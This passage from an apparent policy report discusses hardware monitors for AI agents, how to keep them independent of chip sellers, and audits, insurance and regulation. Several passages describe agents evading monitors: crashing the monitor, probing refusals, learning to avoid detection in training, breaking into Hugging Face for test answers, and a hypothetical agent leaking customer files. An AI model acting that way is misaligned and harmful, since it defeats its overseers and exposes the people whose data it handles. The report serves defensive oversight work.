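A monitor can also cause great damage when nobody attacks it. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers a small file of new detection rules for its Falcon product. On Windows, part of Falcon runs inside the kernel, where it can see more and is harder for other programs to switch off. Falcon supplied 20 values for the rules to check, but one of the new rules required a 21st. Falcon tried to read the missing value from memory it should not have touched, and because the error happened in the kernel, it crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike's checking software had approved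 the file because it assumed Falcon would supply 21 values.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows machines had crashed by then. That was less than 1 per cent of the total, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Many crashed again at every restart, so staff had to repair them by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights, and the insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

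CrowdStrike sent the file to every customer at once. If it had sent the file to 1 per cent of the machines first and waited an hour, roughly 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company now releases such files in stages. But a staged release also delays protection, and if attackers start work within a day, a week-long release leaves most customers exposed long enough to be attacked. A seller could reasonably release new rules over several hours and changes to the monitor's own code much more slowly.

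Sentry runs on its own processor, so a similar mistake would be less likely to crash the server. But Sentry also sits on the only path between the agents and their model, so somebody has to decide whether traffic stops or passes unchecked when Sentry fails. If traffic stops, one bad update could halt every agent in a data centre. If it passes unchecked, an agent could escape monitoring by crashing Sentry. A laboratory that tests hacking skills should halt its agents. The online shop might accept a few unmonitored minutes, provided OpenShell's rules still applied.

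The outage was so large partly because many organisations relied on the same product. Cohen had recommended that users run a variety of defences, since an attacker who could defeat a defence that everyone used could defeat it everywhere. If most AI data centres come to rely on Nvidia's monitor, one flaw or faulty update could affect nearly all of them.

### When the opponent is the agent

A virus writer releases a program and waits to see whether it works, whereas an agent can change its plan in the middle of a task. When OpenShell refuses a request, the agent can try another within seconds, so it may learn a defence's limits in minutes instead of weeks. It can do this without intending any harm; the agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were looking for the answers to a test.

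An agent usually starts each task with no memory of the last one, unless the operator lets it keep notes, so when one agent finds a gap in the monitoring, the others don't automatically learn of it. But an operator may run thousands of agents on the same model, and if one finds a gap while trying to finish an ordinary job, others with similar jobs will probably find it too.

If a developer penalises a model during training only when a monitor catches a violation, undetected violations earn as much reward as honest work, and the next version of the model may be better at avoiding detection. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping at least one monitor out of training and using it only for tests.

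The defender also has advantages that antivirus companies did not have. The operator chooses the agent's tools and can run the same task a hundred times from the same starting point. It can also try to provoke the model into misbehaving in a closed environment before giving it real work.

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that, in simulated tests, recent models evaded action-only monitors more often than earlier models did. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study, monitors that read only a model's written reasoning did significantly better than monitors that saw only its actions. Sentry can read any reasoning that crosses the DPU, but some developers keep their models' full reasoning on their own servers.

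AISI has had to adapt its own security. In August it disclosed that agents in one of its hacking tests had used their internet access to act against real people outside the test. It paused its riskiest tests, tightened the agents' internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. By 1 October it could resume most of the work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Combining monitoring with limits on internet access is sensible because the limits still apply when the monitor misses something.

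### Chips last for years, models for months

A monitoring system's hardware and software change at very different speeds. Large cloud companies typically expect a server to last five or six years. Nvidia introduces new AI chips about once a year, but few operators replace working machines that often. A seller can update software within days, though customers may take much longer to install it. In October, Infosecurity Magazine cited the financial company Moody's as saying that organisations typically need three months to patch a flaw that attackers are already exploiting.

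Developers replace their leading AI models every few months, and open models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, soon gain similar abilities. AISI found that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Even if a monitor can contain today's best closed model, attackers may therefore have a similar open model to use against it in about half a year.

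| Part | Usual time before a change | What the change requires |
|---|---|---|
| Server and DPU | Five or six years | Buying new hardware |
| Firmware and monitoring software | Weeks or months | A signed update, which the operator installs |
| Rules and classifiers | Hours or days | A new file, with some risk of a faulty one |
| Model behind the agent | A few months | Often only a change of setting |

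If an operator changes models every six months, a DPU that stays in service for five years will monitor ten of them. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) found that, when a monitor could not read the agent's reasoning, the gap in ability between monitor and agent helped predict whether the agent would complete a forbidden side task undetected. An operator that upgrades its agents without updating the classifiers on the DPU is therefore probably weakening its monitor.

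The hardware is best suited to tasks that rarely need updating. A DPU that drops traffic to unapproved addresses will do so however capable the sender is, provided nobody can change its settings. Rules for spotting suspicious activity go out of date quickly, so they belong in software that the operator can replace. A flaw in the chip itself is the hardest kind to fix. The maker can sometimes work around it with new firmware, but otherwise it remains until the operator buys another server.

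Each new model makes old test results less useful. An operator whose monitor caught 95 of 100 staged escapes by last spring's model still knows little about how the monitor will perform against this autumn's. The operator can repeat the staged escapes with the new model before giving it any real work and, if the monitor catches many fewer, keep using the old model until better classifiers are ready.

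## Ways to make the monitor independent of its seller

An operator can test its monitor without relying on the seller by staging AI agent escapes itself. Few operators have the staff to do this well, though, and a regulator might not trust the results. Outside testers could help, but they would need access, funding and someone to report to.

Banks have a lot to lose from a faulty monitor and are used to being inspected. Two Spanish banks, BBVA and Santander, are exploring Nvidia's platform, according to *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (Pogorelec, 2026). Suppose another EU bank already uses agents to settle disputed card payments, on its own Nvidia servers with Sentry. The agents are allowed to read customer records and send addresses to an outside checking service. One night an agent finds that it can settle disputes faster by sending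 the service whole customer files, and it sends 40,000 of them over eight hours. The service is an approved destination, so no written rule blocks the traffic, and Sentry's classifiers don't flag it.

Sentry was technically independent of the agent throughout, since the agent never touched it. But Sentry came from a company that profits from agents, and any alarm would have gone only to the bank. The table lists arrangements that could help make a monitor independent of its seller.

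| Arrangement | Independence it can add | Who would usually pay |
|---|---|---|
| Another company's monitor | Financial, in part | The bank |
| Open-source root of trust | Technical, in part | Chip makers |
| Accredited laboratory | Confirms technical independence | The seller |
| Public detection test | Financial and reporting, if the tester can publish freely | Vendors, buyers or a public body |
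| Auditor paid from a common fund | Financial, and reporting if the fund receives the findings | The industry, through a levy |
| Incident reports to a public body | Reporting | The bank and the seller |
| Liability or insurance | None directly, but it makes misses cost the seller more | The seller or the bank |

### Another company's monitor on the same chip

The bank could hire a second company to look for what Nvidia's classifiers miss. In a post on DOCA security, Nvidia describes two ways to do this. Argus, which reads the server's memory, can export its findings through common open-source tools to other companies' security platforms, and CrowdStrike plans to bring them into its Falcon product. Security companies can also write firewalls and AI gateways that run on the BlueField chip. Nvidia already lists products for the chip from Palo Alto Networks and Trend Micro.

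A competitor has a reason to publicise gaps that Nvidia might play down. Trend Micro praised OpenShell's isolation but objected that it does not inspect messages between agents, so one compromised agent could mislead the rest. Trend Micro has its own products to sell, and it made the criticism before Sentry existed, but a buyer can test the claim.

A second monitor adds less if it depends on Argus for its data. Argus contains a policy engine that filters out activity it considers irrelevant, so the other company may never receive something that the engine wrongly discarded. Suppose each monitor misses a share *m* of harmful actions, including a share *s* that both miss because the shared sensor never reports them. If their other misses are unrelated, the two together miss

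*s + (m − s)²/(1 − s)*

If each monitor misses 10 per cent of harmful actions (*m* = 10 per cent) and their misses are independent, the pair misses only 1 per cent. If half of each monitor's misses come from the shared sensor and the rest are independent, the pair misses 5.3 per cent. If all of them come from the shared sensor, the pair misses 10 per cent, the same as one monitor alone.

The bank should therefore give the second monitor its own source of data. The bank's customer database can log every query, and an alert on any agent that reads more than 500 records in an hour would have gone off about six minutes into the leak. The State Department used a similar alert, which it had built itself, to detect the intruders in Microsoft's systems. The main drawback is the staff time needed to check false alarms, because two monitors can raise up to twice as many as one.

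### Open-source roots of trust

Any monitor that runs on the BlueField chip still depends on firmware that Nvidia signs. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced in 2022, makes part of that foundation public. It is an open-source design for a root of trust, the block of circuitry that measures a chip's firmware and signs its attestation reports. Anyone can examine the circuit design and the firmware for mistakes or backdoors. The design also lets a chip's owner add its own signature to Caliptra's firmware, so the manufacturer need not be the only company that approves it.

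An open design doesn't prove that a finished chip matches it, and the manufacturer still certifies the key inside. Caliptra also doesn't affect how well a classifier detects a leak. The bank cannot add Caliptra to servers it already owns, but it can ask Nvidia whether the BlueField-4 or its successor includes it.

### Accredited laboratories

The American and Canadian governments have used accredited laboratories to check cryptographic products since 1995. A vendor chooses a laboratory and pays it to test the product against a published standard. The laboratory sends its evidence to government reviewers, who can question it and who decide whether to issue a certificate. Vendors have a strong reason to take part because US federal agencies must use validated products when they protect sensitive data with cryptography. In the programme's early years, the US standards agency NIST reported that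 laboratories had found security flaws in nearly half of the products they tested.

A vendor that can choose its laboratory is tempted to pick a lenient one, as Gujarat's plants were when they chose their auditors. The government's review makes leniency riskier for the laboratory, but most of the evidence reviewers see comes from the laboratory itself.

For Sentry, a laboratory could test properties that change slowly. It could take full control of the main processor and try to alter the DPU from there, delete a log entry to see whether the deletion shows, and check that a quarantined agent can no longer use its model. The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, already runs a programme called S.A.F.E., in which approved security firms review device firmware and publish short reports tied to the exact version they examined.

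A certificate covers only what the standard requires the laboratory to test. In 2017, a team led by researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that security chips from Infineon had been generating weak encryption keys for years, although some of the affected products had passed government-backed certification. In the bank's case, a certificate could have confirmed that the agent could not switch Sentry off. The leak would still have happened, because Sentry ran all night without detecting it.

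### Public detection tests

Measuring how often Sentry misses a leak requires staging leaks and counting the misses. A useful test would report the share of harms missed and the share of harmless actions flagged, both at the settings customers receive. A single figure would be easy to game, as MITRE's test showed. AV-Comparatives, an Austrian laboratory that tests antivirus products, measures false alarms as well as detection and gives lower awards to products that raise too many false alarms. Vendors pay to enter its main tests, so it is only partly independent financially.

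The test also has to be large enough. If a monitor misses a share *m* of harmful actions, the chance that it catches all of *n* staged ones is (1 − *m*)*ⁿ*. A tester who wants that chance to be at most 5 per cent needs roughly

*n = 3/m*

Catching all 299 staged harms in a test would support a claim that the monitor misses fewer than 1 per cent of such harms, while catching all 20 in a smaller test would support only a claim of fewer than about 14 per cent. The tester should also keep some attacks secret and repeat the test for each new model.

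A tester also needs the right to publish its results. Some software licences forbid customers to do this without the vendor's permission. Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software, banned unapproved reviews in its licence until a New York court ruled against the clause in 2003. OpenShell's Apache licence contains no such ban. The bank should check the terms for Sentry and ask Nvidia to waive any restriction on publishing in writing.

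The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's law on technology risk in finance, already requires banks selected by supervisors to stage realistic attacks on their live systems at least every three years. The most significant banks must use external testers. A bank could ask its testers to try to provoke its agents into leaking data. Supervisors would see a summary of the results, but other buyers of Sentry would not, so it might be better for several banks to pay jointly for one public test.

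### Auditors paid from a common fund

A test measures only the monitor, but an auditor can also ask who set the threshold, which alarms the staff dismissed and why nobody limited how much data the agents could send. The Gujarat experiment suggests that the bank should not choose this auditor or pay them directly.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they assess may end up approving them without proper scrutiny. They list other possible payers, including insurers, a pool run by a regulator, business customers in high-stakes sectors and an industry-wide levy. They consider insurers and regulators especially promising but do not recommend any one model, because there is so little evidence on which works. They call for urgent research and for progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026.

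The AI Evaluator Forum, which several testing organisations founded in December 2025, has a more modest standard called AEF-1. It requires that payment not depend on the result and that evaluators disclose their financial ties. Brundage and colleagues agree with both rules but think they are not enough, since an auditor with a fixed fee may still hope for the next contract. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems or insure against their failures, so they too have an interest in how much auditing there is.

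A levy could be very small. Nvidia's data-centre revenue is running at about $430 billion a year, so a levy of 0.02 per cent would raise $86 million, roughly the annual funding of the UK AI Security Institute, which Brundage and colleagues put at £66 million.

Their proposal covers companies that develop the most advanced models but not companies that only use them, so it would have to be extended to the bank and to sellers of monitors. Banking already has a structure for this. The European Central Bank (ECB) charges the banks it supervises an annual fee and sends inspectors whom the banks do not choose. The ECB could add specialists in agent monitoring.

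Such an inspector would be financially independent and report independently, but would visit only occasionally. If the bank had given its agents access to the checking service a week after the inspection, the report would have been out of date before the leak. Brundage and colleagues suggest a full assessment of management once or twice a year, an extra review after a major change or incident, and automatic checks on anything that changes daily.

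### Incident reports to a public body

Even a good auditor will usually learn of the leak late, and the bank may prefer to keep it quiet. A duty to report serious incidents directly to a public body removes that choice. It also allows the public body to warn other operators, which matters when hundreds of them run the same monitor. The direct burden is small, mostly staff time during a crisis, although an early report can help attackers if it leaks before a fix is ready.

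The bank can report only what it has noticed. If Sentry misses the leak and the database has no alert, nobody knows there is anything to report. A reporting duty therefore needs a second way to detect leaks.

Reports of near misses would be valuable too. If Sentry had blocked the files in time, the bank would have suffered no harm and might have told no one, even though another bank's agents could try the same thing the next day. American aviation has collected confidential reports of near misses since 1976, through a system run by NASA rather than the agency that punishes pilots. A similar system for agents could accept reports from operators, sellers and the organisations that agents attack.

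A public body could also make it harder to falsify the record of an incident. The bank's DPU could send that body a short fingerprint of Sentry's log every hour. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about customers, but if the bank later handed over an altered log, the log would not match the fingerprint. Web browsers already rely on similar public logs to expose false security certificates.

### Liability and insurance

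The seller may still lose very little when its monitor misses something, but a contract can make it bear more of the loss. In the earlier example, a seller that bore 1 per cent of the cost of a missed breach had a threshold of 9.1 per cent, against 0.1 per cent for someone who bore the full cost. If the contract made the seller pay 10 per cent of the cost, its threshold would fall to about 1 per cent, and at 50 per cent it would be 0.2 per cent.

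Software contracts usually limit the seller's liability. After the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, Delta Air Lines put its losses at about $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract capped the company's liability in the single-digit millions. Delta sued, and in 2025 a judge in Georgia let much of the case proceed. OpenShell's licence disclaims nearly all liability, and if Nvidia doesn't charge separately for Sentry, a cap based on fees could be close to zero.

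Some security companies accept part of the risk. Since 2018, CrowdStrike has offered customers of one of its managed services a warranty of up to $1 million against breaches. A bank with enough bargaining power could ask Nvidia for something similar. Fault would be hard to prove, because Nvidia could reasonably reply that the bank wrote a policy that let the agents send files to the checking service.

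Insurance shifts the loss to a company with a strong reason to measure the risk well. An insurer could require test results for Sentry before covering the bank, and charge more if the results were poor. Some insurers currently exclude harm from AI because they have too little data to price it, according to Brundage and colleagues. Those that offer cover would do better to base the price on staged tests and prompt incident reports than on a clean record, which a weak monitor can also produce.

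### What the law requires

No EU or American rule in force in early December 2026 appears to require an operator to use a monitor independent of the chip maker. Several rules require some items on the list, mostly incident reporting.

| Rule | Who has to comply | Deadline for a first report | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | Under the code, independent evaluation if qualified evaluators are available |
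| EU DORA | Banks and other financial companies | 4 hours after classing an incident as major, and within 24 hours of noticing it | Staged attacks for selected companies |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products sold in the EU | 24 hours after learning of an exploited flaw or severe incident, since September 2026 | For some security products, from December 2027 |
| US federal banking rule | Banks | 36 hours after deciding that an incident is serious enough | None specific to AI |
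| California's SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None required, but developers must describe any they use |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models, from January 2027 | 72 hours | None required |

The EU's code of practice comes closest to requiring independent audits of frontier models. It is voluntary, but Brundage and colleagues explain that developers who follow it are presumed to comply with the AI Act. When they wrote in January, most leading developers had signed, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not. The code makes an exception for developers who cannot find a qualified evaluator, which could matter a lot while there are so few qualified evaluators.

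The Cyber Resilience Act is more relevant to Nvidia as a seller. From December 2027, makers of intrusion detection and prevention systems will need an outside body to assess their products before they can sell them in the EU. Sentry detects and blocks misbehaving agents, so it may well fall into this category. The assessment would cover how securely Nvidia builds and maintains the product, but not necessarily how many harmful actions it catches.

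California's law defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. A loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls can also count, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. July's break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI might not have had to report it under this law.

US federal law appears to impose no general duty on AI developers to report incidents or submit to audits. The banking rule applies whether an agent, an intruder or a power cut causes the incident.

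In the example, DORA would probably require the bank to report the leak to its supervisor, and EU data-protection law would require a separate report. Neither law would require the bank to tell other users of Sentry what the monitor had missed. Nvidia would have to report an exploited flaw in its product, but a classifier's failure to recognise a harmful request may not count as such a flaw.

Liability rules would help the bank very little. From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a new product liability law that covers software and does not require victims to prove negligence. But only individuals can claim, and a breach of privacy alone is not enough. The bank's claim against Nvidia would depend mainly on its contract.

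### Access and skill

Outsiders may not be able to do all this work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide assess the safety of frontier AI full-time. Many other experts hold shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in a company they audit, but would let other team members do so if they disclose it. In finance, a client that provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's fees is a common warning sign, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could stay below that with so few possible clients.

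Nvidia would have good reason to limit auditors' access, because secrecy makes Sentry's classifiers harder to evade. Auditors can work on the seller's premises, on its equipment and under confidentiality agreements, as they do before company mergers. But Brundage and colleagues do not think auditors can yet rule out deliberate deception by an AI company, even with deep access. Sentry's auditors would probably have to take some of what Nvidia told them on trust.

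The bank can take the cheapest measures without these specialists. Its own staff can write the database alert, and its compliance department can approve requests for wider permissions. *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how Salesforce has connected OpenShell to the messaging service Slack so that people can review agents' activity and accept or reject such requests. Compliance staff still work for the bank, but they are under less pressure to settle disputes quickly than the team that runs the agents.

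### More parties, more ways in

Every company with access to the monitor is another possible route for an intruder. If each has a 1 per cent chance of a serious breach in a year and the breaches are unrelated, the chance that at least one of five suffers a breach is

*1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9 per cent*

Giving five companies full control would be a serious risk, but few of them need it. Testers can work on a copy of the system with invented customers. Auditors can read records without being able to change them. The second monitor could be allowed to stop agents but not to release them or edit the policy. An intruder who took it over could then halt the bank's dispute service but could not free a quarantined agent.

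Exported records also need protection. Nvidia promises that Argus's exports do not expose personal information. But Sentry also reads the messages between agents and their models, and at this bank those messages contain customers' names and payments. If the bank sent full copies to another company to check for leaks, it could expose that customer data.

### Checks can slow repairs

Government validation of cryptography shows how an outside check can delay a fix. Each certificate applies to a particular version, so a vendor that changes the code may have to return to the laboratory and then wait for reviewers, sometimes for more than a year. Federal agencies have had to choose between a certified version and a newer one that fixed a known flaw. A similar delay would be worse for a monitor, because attackers can start to exploit a published flaw within a day.

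Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI company's certificate should remain valid only while the conditions behind it hold, and that after a major change it should be flagged or downgraded until someone has reviewed the change. Under this rule, Nvidia could release an urgent repair to Sentry immediately, and the certificate would be provisional until a laboratory had checked the new version.

Classifiers may change every day, too often for a laboratory to examine each update. A computer could instead test each update before release on a standard set of staged harms and ordinary tasks, and publish the rates of missed harms and false alarms. An outside body could keep the set secret and change part of it regularly. Testing on even one Windows machine would probably have caught CrowdStrike's faulty file.
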